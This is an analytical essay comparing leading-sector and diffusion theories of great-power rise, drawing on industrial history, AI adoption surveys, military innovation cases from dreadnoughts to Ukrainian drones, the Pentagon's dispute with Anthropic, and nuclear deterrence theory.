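The second industrial revolution is a sharper test of leading-sector theory. Germany had the most admired new industry. On the eve of the First World War, its firms made close to 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, and their research laboratories were the model for everyone else. Ding reads the theory as predicting that Germany would take the economic lead, but Angus Maddison's estimates show that it did not.

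| | GDP per head, 1870 | GDP per head, 1913 | GDP, 1870 (billions) | GDP, 1913 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,445 | $5,301 | $98 | $517 |
| Germany | $1,839 | $3,648 | $72 | $237 |
| Britain | $3,190 | $4,921 | $100 | $225 |

*All figures are in 1990 dollars.*

Ding credits machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. American gunmakers developed milling machines and turret lathes that cut metal parts precisely enough to be swapped between guns. Makers of sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars adopted the same tools because they also needed precisely cut metal. The United States also trained people to use these tools. A federal law of 1862 gave the states land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and engineering, and by the historian David Noble's count, the number of engineering graduates rose from about 100 a year in 1870 to 4,300 by 1914.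 Even in chemicals, as Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarize the argument in their review, Germany had the star scientists, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across many more industries.

The table supports this story less than it first appears to. Output per head grew only slightly faster in the United States than in Germany, at about 1.8 per cent a year compared with 1.6 per cent. Most of the difference in total output came from population growth, as the American population more than doubled from about 40 million to 98 million. American manufacturing was also already far more productive than British manufacturing in 1870. Stephen Broadberry compared the three economies by sector and found that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services. This fits the idea that broad gains matter more than one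 outstanding industry, but it weakens the claim that machine tools were the cause.

Defenders of the leading-sector theory can reply that steel was as much a new industry as dyes, and that in 1913 the United States made about 32 million tons of it, against 18 million in Germany and 8 million in Britain. Modelski and Thompson themselves counted the United States as the leader of this period. But because the theory predicts German leadership if you pick dyes and American leadership if you pick steel, America's success doesn't really refute it or give it much support.

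### Japan and the United States, 1960 to 2000

Japan is the strongest evidence for diffusion theory. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and, by the late 1980s, in memory chips, so leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. By Ding's figures, Japanese GDP per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s and total GDP reached 71 per cent, before Japan's challenge faded.

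Ding's explanation is that the United States was much better at *using* computers. American universities awarded about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986. Japanese universities expanded their computer science teaching more slowly and left more of the training to employers. By the mid-1990s the United States had more than twice as many personal computers per person as Japan.

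The productivity gains from computers took a long time to show. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3 per cent a year over the following decade, with large gains in shops and wholesalers that had reorganised around computers. In another of the reviews, the historian Victor Seow writes that computers did not change services in Japan deeply enough to produce a similar rise.

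David Kang, a political scientist, doubts that computers had much to do with Japan's failure to match the American economy. He argues that Japan had too few people and that its politics had grown complacent. Japanese output rose from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019, or less than 1 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion. Kang blames the missing $5 trillion on reforms that Japan never made. He sees China as a different kind of rival because it has four times America's population and can therefore equal American output with a quarter of the output per head.

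Ding answers that size and efficiency both count, citing Beckley's measure of power, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. With 65 per cent of American GDP and four times the people, China would score 0.65² / 4, or about 11 per cent of the American figure. Ding and Kang disagree about what power is. If total output decides who is strongest, Kang is right that China can catch up with the United States more easily than Japan could.

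Neither of them covers Japan's financial crash in much detail. Share and land prices collapsed after 1989, and for much of the next decade banks lent to companies that could not repay them. That would have hurt growth even if Japan had trained more programmers. Diffusion theory explains the acceleration of US growth after 1995 well, but it is weaker at explaining why Japan's growth stalled.

### Can anyone use the theory in advance?

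The political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Governments would need to recognise a general-purpose technology before its effects appear, then wait decades for benefits that would go to a later government. Ding replies that researchers have begun to find ways of spotting such technologies early, for instance by counting how many fields of invention have patents that mention them. Ding adds that leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

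Drezner also criticises Ding's book for leaving out politics. Ding largely concedes this, and suggests that governments neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread thinly over many people, while a subsidy for a favoured industry creates a small group of winners who will lobby for it. Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions make for good skill infrastructure, since otherwise one can always find some in the country that won. Ding admits to not having done this. The institutions changed from evening lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another, and only their function stayed the same.

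Seow's question has turned out to be the most practical one for AI. What counts as successful uptake, and who decides?

### How widely firms use AI

Two surveys conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 produced very different estimates of the share of US firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a Census Bureau survey of employers, puts it at 18 per cent. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries put it at 78 per cent, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the survey. The same survey found rates of 71 per cent in Britain, 65 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in Australia.

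Firm size explains part of the gap. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a corner shop and a car maker as one firm each, and most American firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees, which raises the rate of AI use from 18 per cent to 32 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the survey questions. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks, while the executives were reporting on several kinds of AI, from text generation to data processing.

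AI use among U.S. firms has grown slowly by the official count. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8 per cent of firms used AI at the start of May 2026. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function, so a jump between the two series would reflect only the broader question.

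Unlike the United States, China has set targets for AI adoption. The "AI Plus" guideline, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims for a penetration rate above 70 per cent for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and above 90 per cent by 2030. The country is supposed to become an "intelligent society" by 2035, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that Beijing gave no guidance on how to measure penetration.

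Chinese officials have since published several different figures for AI adoption. On 1 December 2026, the national planning agency put AI's penetration of key industries at over 80 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). A day later, the industry ministry reported that over 30 per cent of major manufacturers were applying AI, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). In September, a state research centre had found AI in 34.2 per cent of "key scenarios" in manufacturing, up 5.5 points in a year. It also found that only 10.6 per cent of larger manufacturers were using large AI models to change how they work, as Ma and Wang (2026) reported in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*. This last figure, the lowest of the four, is probably the closest to what Ding means by diffusion.

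Independent surveys do not settle which country is ahead. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares three of them in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The last row of the table comes from China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026).

| Who was asked, and when | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 65% | 83% |
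| Organisations using AI, March 2025 (McKinsey) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 (Microsoft) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| People using generative AI, late 2025 (St. Louis Fed; Chinese internet agency) | 54.6% (working-age adults) | 42.8% (whole population) |

The United States leads in surveys of individuals, while surveys of organisations are mixed. China is clearly ahead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States, though it also has far more factory workers. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which lets firms rent AI by the hour instead of installing it. The common claim that America invents while China applies is plausible for factories but doubtful for offices, where most Americans work.

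### Investment and returns

American companies are investing as if leading-sector theory were true. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in late 2025 that big technology firms would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. They would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that spending, up from roughly $50 billion at the time. American private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, according to Pearls and Irritations' *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems*.

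Spending on AI counts towards GDP long before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. CSIS calculates that, without data-centre equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. That somewhat overstates the spending's contribution, since the country imported much of the equipment and imports do not add to GDP. Still, neither theory is about the kind of growth that comes from a building boom.

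Competition could also keep the monopoly profits small. China Innovation Watch estimates that one Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run at scale as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CSIS cites Airbnb, an American company that relies on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. A leading-sector theorist would see a Chinese product winning an American customer. In Ding's terms, the United States gains because an American firm does its work more cheaply, while Airbnb's use of the model adds little to Alibaba's profits if the model is free to download.

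NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes the effects of AI to date as small. In the survey of executives, 89 per cent said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity in the previous three years, and on average it had raised sales per employee by 0.29 per cent. American executives expected a 2.3 per cent gain over 2026 to 2028, or about 0.8 points a year. If that pace lasted for 20 years and a rival gained nothing, America's economy would become about 16 per cent larger relative to the rival's. But the executives answered before February 2026, and the models they had in mind were much weaker than those on sale by the end of that year.

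Chinese firms have also struggled to get returns from AI. Accenture, a consulting company, surveyed 160 of them in 2026. Of those that had run AI trials, 88 per cent had moved beyond the trial stage, up from 46 per cent a year earlier. But the share that had turned their investment into revenue, profit or efficiency rose only from 9 to 14 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*. American small businesses reported better results. In a Goldman Sachs survey in August 2026, 86 per cent used AI and 93 per cent of those users reported a positive effect, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). However, all the businesses surveyed had been through a Goldman training programme, and only 15 per cent had fully built AI into their core operations.

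### What sets the pace

Ding's theory predicts the slow returns seen from AI at this stage, but returns would also be slow if AI were a disappointment. The length of the wait matters a great deal to governments because, if AI takes as long as electricity did, today's leaders will have left office long before it changes the balance of power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations. They call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But while AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, a new drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. Better models alone do not shorten those trials. Somebody has to change how trials work, and Kapoor and his co-authors want research on how to do that, rather than simply accepting the delay.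 Narayanan and Kapoor had made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where "normal" covers even electricity and the internet.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies hold the opposing view that a sufficiently capable AI would easily overcome such obstacles. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. In their review of Ding, Wei and Solingen similarly ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could drive its own diffusion.

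There is a good argument that AI will spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the work of adoption itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems, converting the records and teaching the staff. People can also use AI through the networks and devices they already have. Where an established firm refuses to change, a new one built around AI can take its customers. Adoption has been faster so far. According to China Innovation Watch, nearly 55 per cent of working-age adults had adopted generative AI three years after its mass-market launch, compared with about 20 per cent of Americans for personal computers and 30 per cent for the internet at the same stage.

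However, opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital, and the firms in the Accenture survey stalled between starting to use AI and reorganising their work around it. AI can do more and more of the technical work of adoption, but it can't approve a drug, accept legal liability for a mistake or overrule a manager who resists change. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones, and reorganising a company is very open-ended. Most likely, the wait will be shorter than it was for electricity, and rules and management will cause more of the remaining delay than a shortage of engineers.

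If AI models can do much of the engineering, a country with few engineers could catch up quickly, as long as somebody will sell it the models or the chips to run them on. That would weaken the part of Ding's theory that predicts *which* state gains. China still seems to think skills matter. Its internet society launched a programme in December 2026 to train people in deploying AI, according to the Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

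## Why armed forces gain unequally from the same technology

Armed forces, like hospitals and factories, have to fit new machines into their work, but they get less feedback. A firm that uses a technology badly soon loses customers, while an army may go decades without a major war, then discover within weeks of fighting one that a rival with similar equipment has learned to use it better.

In May 1940, Germany gained more than France and Britain did from the tanks, lorries, radios and aircraft that all three had. France alone had more tanks than the Germans sent against it, but German commanders massed theirs, used aircraft in place of slow-moving artillery and kept advancing after they broke through. France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the invasion.

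### Cost and disruption

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why armed forces gain unequally from the same technology with adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his theory, an armed force needs money and organisational flexibility to make use of an innovation. Horowitz uses these two requirements to predict who will adopt an innovation, how fast it will spread and whether the first adopter will keep its advantage.

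The financial requirement depends on the unit price and on whether civilians also pay for the technology. Merchants and passengers paid for most of Europe's railways, so armies could use them cheaply, but only navies buy aircraft carriers. The organisational requirement is high if an innovation changes what a force regards as its main job or threatens its highest-status members, such as the fighter pilots who run many air forces.

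| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads fast, and the first adopter's advantage is short (mass-produced rifles) | Flexible newcomers gain on established forces (suicide bombing) |
| Expensive | Rich states adopt it and poor ones fall behind (dreadnought battleships) | Few adopt it, and those who master it keep a long lead (aircraft carriers) |

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier to show how an inventor can lose its lead. The Royal Navy built the first carrier in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleship fleet and at first wanted carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could sink ships on its own. Britain's carrier raid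 on Taranto in November 1940 crippled three Italian battleships, but it used 21 aircraft from one carrier, while Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a year later with about 350 aircraft from six. Britain also fell behind because the Royal Air Force had controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars.

Copying carrier warfare is hard even for states that can afford the ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China had been working on it for two decades by 2018 and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent.

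The theory's weak point is that flexibility is hard to measure before an organisation tries to adopt a technology. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used age, reasoning that older groups resist change. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected, in an exchange published by the academic review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, that size would be a better measure. Anyone ranking today's armies would also have to choose between age and size, and some of the largest armies are among the youngest. Horowitz acknowledges that explanations based on military culture have a similar problem, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

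### HMS Dreadnought

Britain put its own naval lead at risk when it completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. Older battleships could no longer fight in the main line against a ship like this, and Britain had about twice as many of these older ships as Germany.

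Britain could not have protected its old fleet for long by holding back, because the American and Japanese navies already had the same idea. Going first at least gave Britain a lead in the new naval race.

| Dreadnoughts in service | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1909 | 7 | 2 |
| End of 1911 | 14 | 9 |
| Start of the war, August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

*Both columns include battlecruisers, which had similar guns but gave up armour for speed. The British total for 1914 includes one Australian ship. Two more German battleships were just entering service.*

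The dreadnought gave Germany a fresh start, and its fleet went from about half the size of Britain's, counted in older battleships, to nearly 60 per cent, counted in dreadnoughts. But Germany needed enough ships to break a British blockade, and it still had too few. Britain had more shipyards and spent about twice as much on its navy. In 1909, when the British government feared that Germany was secretly building faster, Parliament paid for eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Germany also had to prepare for a land war against France and Russia, and the army eventually took priority.

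Brazil shows the difference between buying a weapon and being able to use it. It ordered two dreadnoughts from British yards and had both in service in 1910, before France, Russia or Italy had any. That November the crews mutinied against flogging and turned the guns towards Rio de Janeiro. The government gave in, and the navy then disabled the guns for fear of another revolt.

Historians disagree about why Britain built the ship, but their disagreement doesn't change the ship counts. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry* warns that analysts who compare the two rivalries rely on dated scholarship, especially the books Arthur Marder published in 1940 and 1961. Marder put the German threat at the centre of British naval policy, while later historians have given more weight to France, Russia and the cost of defending an empire.

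### Why complex weapons became harder to copy

Germany matched Dreadnought within three to five years because its industry made up for the navy's poor start. Gilli and Gilli report that German designers had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept drawing obsolete ships until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had also obstructed research on turbines. But six inches of Krupp's armour plate stopped about as much as eight inches of British plate, and German chemical firms supplied better propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 per cent of British shells hitting compared with 2.3 per cent of German ones.

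Gilli and Gilli compare the German case with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China's economy was growing faster than Germany's had, and China had more access to foreign firms and a large amount of stolen data. Even so, Gilli and Gilli judged that China's own stealth fighter was still inferior twenty years after the programme began.

One explanation for these unequal gains is the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every part has to work with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

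A state that wants to copy a military technology needs laboratories, test ranges and machine tools that civilian industry does not have. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them, which made the machines Toshiba sold it so valuable. The state also needs tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When American engineers tried to reproduce a warhead material from the 1980s, most of the people who had made it were gone, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

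Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, objected that Dreadnought combined existing inventions and was always going to be easier to copy than a stealth aircraft. Gilli and Gilli reply in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day, with turbines and fire-control equipment that were barely out of development, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. The reply is fair, but two cases cannot establish a trend over 150 years.

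Gilli and Gilli's forecast about China also looks less accurate now. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-built fighters and missiles to shoot down Indian aircraft, including, according to American officials, at least one French-built Rafale. The battle shows that Chinese industry can make modern radars and missiles work together in combat, the integration that Gilli and Gilli considered hardest. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* goes further and presents the battle as a sign that China has caught up with the West or passed it. One air battle in which neither side flew a stealth fighter is too little evidence for that.

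AI only partly fits the argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy. A trained model is a file, and a stolen or published copy works as well as the original, so nobody has to reproduce it part by part. Knowing how to train the next model is harder to copy, much like knowing how to build a jet engine.

### Radar in Germany and Britain

Radar detects aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Germany had an early lead. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device for detecting ships in 1904, and by 1939 Germany's Freya warning radar was better engineered than anything Britain had along its coast. Freya was mobile and could turn to search in any direction, while Britain's Chain Home stations needed fixed masts over 100 metres tall and could only search out to sea.

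Britain's advantage was in getting radar information to its pilots. In 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, scientists and airmen began practising interceptions at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, to learn what a controller would need to know. By the summer of 1940, radar operators were telephoning their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff combined overlapping reports into a single track for each raid. Volunteers from the Observer Corps followed aircraft once they had crossed the coast. Plotters moved markers across large map tables, and controllers watching the tables radioed directions to the pilots. This let fighters stay on the ground until a raid approached instead of wearing out engines and crews on patrol. Before the war, controllers did well if half their fighters found the enemy, but during the Battle of Britain more than 80 per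 cent often did.

Germany had no such system when it needed one in December 1939. A Freya radar on the island of Wangerooge detected 22 British bombers about 110 kilometres away. The first officers told of this suggested that the operators were tracking seagulls, and the fighters took off late. They still shot down 12 of the bombers, because the British had sent them in daylight without an escort. Germany could not count on an experimental radar and a lucky encounter to stop a larger attack.

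German officers could organise air defence, but they had seen little need for it because they expected to win short wars by attacking. Once British bombers started coming at night, the German air force built a chain of radars, controlled its fighters from the ground, and inflicted heavy losses. This fits Horowitz's emphasis on what a force regards as its main job. It also suggests that some differences between armed forces will disappear once one of them starts losing.

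### How forces fight

The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes a similar argument about land warfare in *Military Power*. Biddle argues that battles are usually decided by force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which armies use what they have. By 1914 firepower had become so lethal that troops who advanced in the open in large groups were likely to die. By 1918 the better armies had learned to spread out, use cover, pin the enemy down with covering fire and hold reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. As weapons improve, armies that have not mastered it suffer more, while those that have are much less exposed.

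*Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of Biddle's book, describes three cases he chose because they seemed to favour rival explanations. In March 1918, Germany broke through the British lines although the weapons of the day were supposed to favour the defender. In July 1944, Britain attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but failed to break out. The third case is the 1991 Gulf War, whose outcome others had credited to American technology. Biddle replies that the technology did so much damage because Iraqi troops were badly dug in and poorly trained.

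Biddle also finds that the standard measures of national capability predict the winners of wars no better than a coin toss, which is a serious problem for any index that adds up steel output and troop numbers. Another review, *Military Power* (2005), describes the theory more modestly, giving force employment a role as large as those of numbers and technology. That version is easier to defend, because good tactics cannot save an army with no ammunition, and forces at sea and in the air have less cover.

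### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies change many parts of an armed force at once and also raise the output of the factories that supply it. Electricity, for example, gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and the instruments that let dreadnoughts aim at distant targets, rather than the electric death rays that inventors predicted in the 1880s and 1890s.

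These changes took decades. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armies also struggled to keep skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology helps the armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They compare Britain with Russia, whose army sponsored electrical research and trained specialists but had few domestic electrical firms or engineers to call on. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. Its commanders sent orders by radio without properly encoding them. The Germans intercepted the orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

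Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a check, since they appeared at about the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in them. The comparison helps, but the result may simply reflect how many skilled people each technology required. A poor country can more easily find the few hundred experts a submarine force needs than the thousands of competent people needed to handle signals in every unit of an army.

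### Horowitz's fork

In 2018 Horowitz described AI as an enabling technology, like the combustion engine, and considered two ways its military use could develop. In one, armed forces can adapt commercial AI. If so, it should spread quickly, because companies in many countries would copy one another for profit and governments could hire their own countries' companies. First-mover advantages, the gains from being first that last after others follow, would be small. States would have systems of about equal quality, so they would compete by building more of them.

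The most useful military systems might be hard to adapt from civilian ones. Companies don't need software to coordinate battles, and even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, has to withstand jamming and deliberate deception in war. Training might also require so much compute that only the richest states could afford it. In that case, early adopters could keep their lead for years, and the competition would narrow to a few great powers.

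Horowitz expected organisational change to matter, and thought the leading power was the most likely to neglect it. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, spread easily because it threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have competed with pilots. The US Navy instead chose to buy a drone that refuels piloted aircraft.

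Ding and Dafoe reject the prediction that commercial AI will make armed forces more equal. They argue that buying an AI model will not transform an army, just as buying a generator did not electrify one. If the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian AI industries behind them, the existing ranking could become harder to change. They also suggest that if AI takes as long as electricity did, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

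Chang's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, reaches a similar ranking by studying supply chains. Chang argues that if autonomous weapons proved decisive, the United States would almost certainly exploit them better than China for at least ten years, because it and its allies control the production of advanced AI chips. Chang also concludes that China probably could not make up for this by taking chips from its civilian economy or using older ones. This forecast depends on autonomous weapons needing large numbers of advanced chips.

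### AI in recent wars

The war in Ukraine has so far supported much of Horowitz's argument that military AI spreads quickly when it is based on commercial technology. Both sides build small drones from hobbyist parts, and each copies the other's improvements within months. In early 2025, researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to such drones. Most of the drones still had a human pilot, so this is only partial evidence about AI.

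AI matters most in the last part of a drone's flight, when jamming can cut the link to the pilot. Software that recognises the target can then steer the drone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The same year, Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia processor, of a kind sold for ordinary robots, in a Russian attack drone. This discovery weakens Chang's forecast, at least for small drones, which do not need the restricted chips used to train frontier models.

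The advantage has not been stable. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, autonomous platforms in Ukraine have become less effective since late summer 2024 because of jamming, false GPS signals and other defences. These defences also give armed forces more reason to build fully autonomous weapons, which need no radio link that an enemy could jam. Russia also got around jamming without AI by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, and Ukraine soon used them too.

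According to National Security Journal, the wars in Ukraine and Iran show that technology now adds to the numbers armed forces can field instead of substituting for them. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might bring quantity back into warfare in this way. But quantity favours states that can manufacture more. The Hoover Institution (2025) noted that Ukraine was testing drones that it said would run almost entirely on AI, while China, Russia and Iran together had a significant advantage in industrial capacity. Easy copying of the software therefore may not make states more equal in power. It may instead shift the competition to motors, batteries and explosives, where China is very strong.

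Some of what Ukraine has learned would be hard to get from civilian sources. By the end of 2024 it had collected about two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train software to recognise vehicles under camouflage or smoke. In 2024 Ukraine also made drones a separate branch of its armed forces and introduced a scheme in which units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment. Russia created its own drone branch in 2025. Armed forces at peace have been slower to change, just as Germany's air force was slow to adapt to radar before the bombing of Germany began.

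Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied an American army corps and reported in 2024 that it could match the targeting output of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 then. The corps had spent several years adapting Maven through repeated exercises, and an army that bought the same software would not get that result in its first year. CSIS's *The Next Offset* criticizes American planners for focusing on autonomous systems and AI at the expense of the harder question of how to fight China with them.

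The evidence supports Horowitz's prediction about commercially driven AI for cheap weapons, and Ding and Dafoe's argument for whole armed forces. But Ding and Dafoe's timetable looks too slow. Electricity took about four decades to spread through the leading armed forces, while software that steers a drone to its target became a practical weapon little more than a decade after the breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

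Cyber capabilities may spread even faster because they need no factory. In July 2026, British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that any state with the hardware can run. It could sometimes break into a weakly defended network unaided. The best closed models succeeded far more often, so the leaders still had an advantage.

### When a company owns the capability

States buy most of their weapons from companies but usually decide for themselves how to use them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether this also applies to AI. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products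 from its supply chain as a security risk.

The US government excluded Anthropic from the military supply chain under two different laws, and the courts split. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the law on adversaries compromising military systems. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent.

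A government that runs an AI model on its own computers can stop the supplier from switching it off, but it still depends on choices the supplier made in training. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence in one case: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the appeals court found that fear reasonable. According to Mondaq, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

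The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. It can turn to other American developers, but it has given up one of the leading models, and units that had built their work around Claude have to test a replacement and learn where it fails. The US Army of 1910 could train more electricians when industry hired away the ones it had. Training its own frontier model would be far harder for the Pentagon, because the same few companies employ most of the people and own most of the computers it would need.

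## Nuclear weapons and the comparison with AI

In 1945 the US government owned every atomic bomb in the world and controlled the laboratories and factories that made them, so no supplier could attach conditions to their use, as Anthropic later tried to do with its AI model. But the government still had to work out how the bombs would affect its position among the great powers.

### The theory of the nuclear revolution

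Within a year of Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that the main change was speed. Ordinary bombs could already destroy a city, but only through a long campaign that gave the defender time to fight back. A few aircraft carrying atomic bombs could now do it in a day. Brodie disagreed with the many scientists who had built the bomb and concluded that it favoured aggressors. He argued that it did so only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A state that lost its own cities a few hours after destroying its enemy's would have won nothing worth that loss, and even a good chance of retaliation should be enough to deter it. American forces had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on" their main purpose had to be averting them.

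Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which requires that some weapons survive it. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can win a nuclear war. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Jervis built a general theory on this point, now known as the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to a summary by Jervis, quoted in *Variable MADness*, the theory predicts peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that have little to do with who has more weapons.

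Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, explained that numbers should matter so little because a government considering war has to ask how many cities it might lose, and expecting to lose two rather than ten will hardly make it bolder. Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, recount that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. Suppose an enemy of Britain had 100 warheads and expected 20 to survive an attack. Doubling its arsenal might leave it with 40, but Britain would be no more afraid of 40 than of 20.

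Technical superiority also matters less with nuclear weapons. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete because battleships fought one another. Waltz noted that missiles do not fight other missiles, so an old missile that can survive an attack and reach its target still deters a state with newer ones.

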